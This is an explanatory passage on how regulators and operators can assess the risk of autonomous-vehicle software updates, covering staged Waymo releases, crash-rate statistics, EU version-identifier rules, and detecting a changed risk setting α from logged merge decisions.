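Favarò and colleagues describe the release as a way to control risk. Waymo introduces a new version gradually, limits its mileage, and checks whether it performs as predicted. If a version has driven 1 million hours without a fatal crash, its fatal crash rate could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But if the operator allows only another 100,000 hours before the next review, the expected number of fatal crashes in that period is at most 0.3.

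Regulators need their own data to do the same. American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe CERTAIN, a European project that is developing methods through 2028 for continuous assessment, including after software updates. To let regulators assess risk settings, companies would also have to report mileage separately for each software version and setting. This is an inference from the problem of combined records.

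The EU rules require a new software version identifier when an update alters a function relevant to approval. Changing α would arguably count as such an update, even if the developer edited only one number in a configuration file. Other updates can change what the same α does, so a review should also follow changes to the cost table, the prediction model, the planning interval or the adaptation rule. The setting should also be reviewed if observed collisions exceed the predicted rate, blocked lanes increase, or one group of road users fares worse.

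An assessor who relied on crash counts alone would be slow to detect a bad update. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it takes about 14 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it takes more than 800 million miles, about three times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

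An assessor could detect a changed setting much sooner from the car's decisions. With the usual costs on the slip road, a car at α = 0.4 merges only if the predicted collision probability is at most 0.008, while at α = 0.6 the limit is 0.012. A single logged merge at 0.01 would therefore show that the car isn't using the approved 0.4. The log should also record the gap in seconds, because an update that lowers the predicted probabilities can make the car accept smaller gaps without any change in α.
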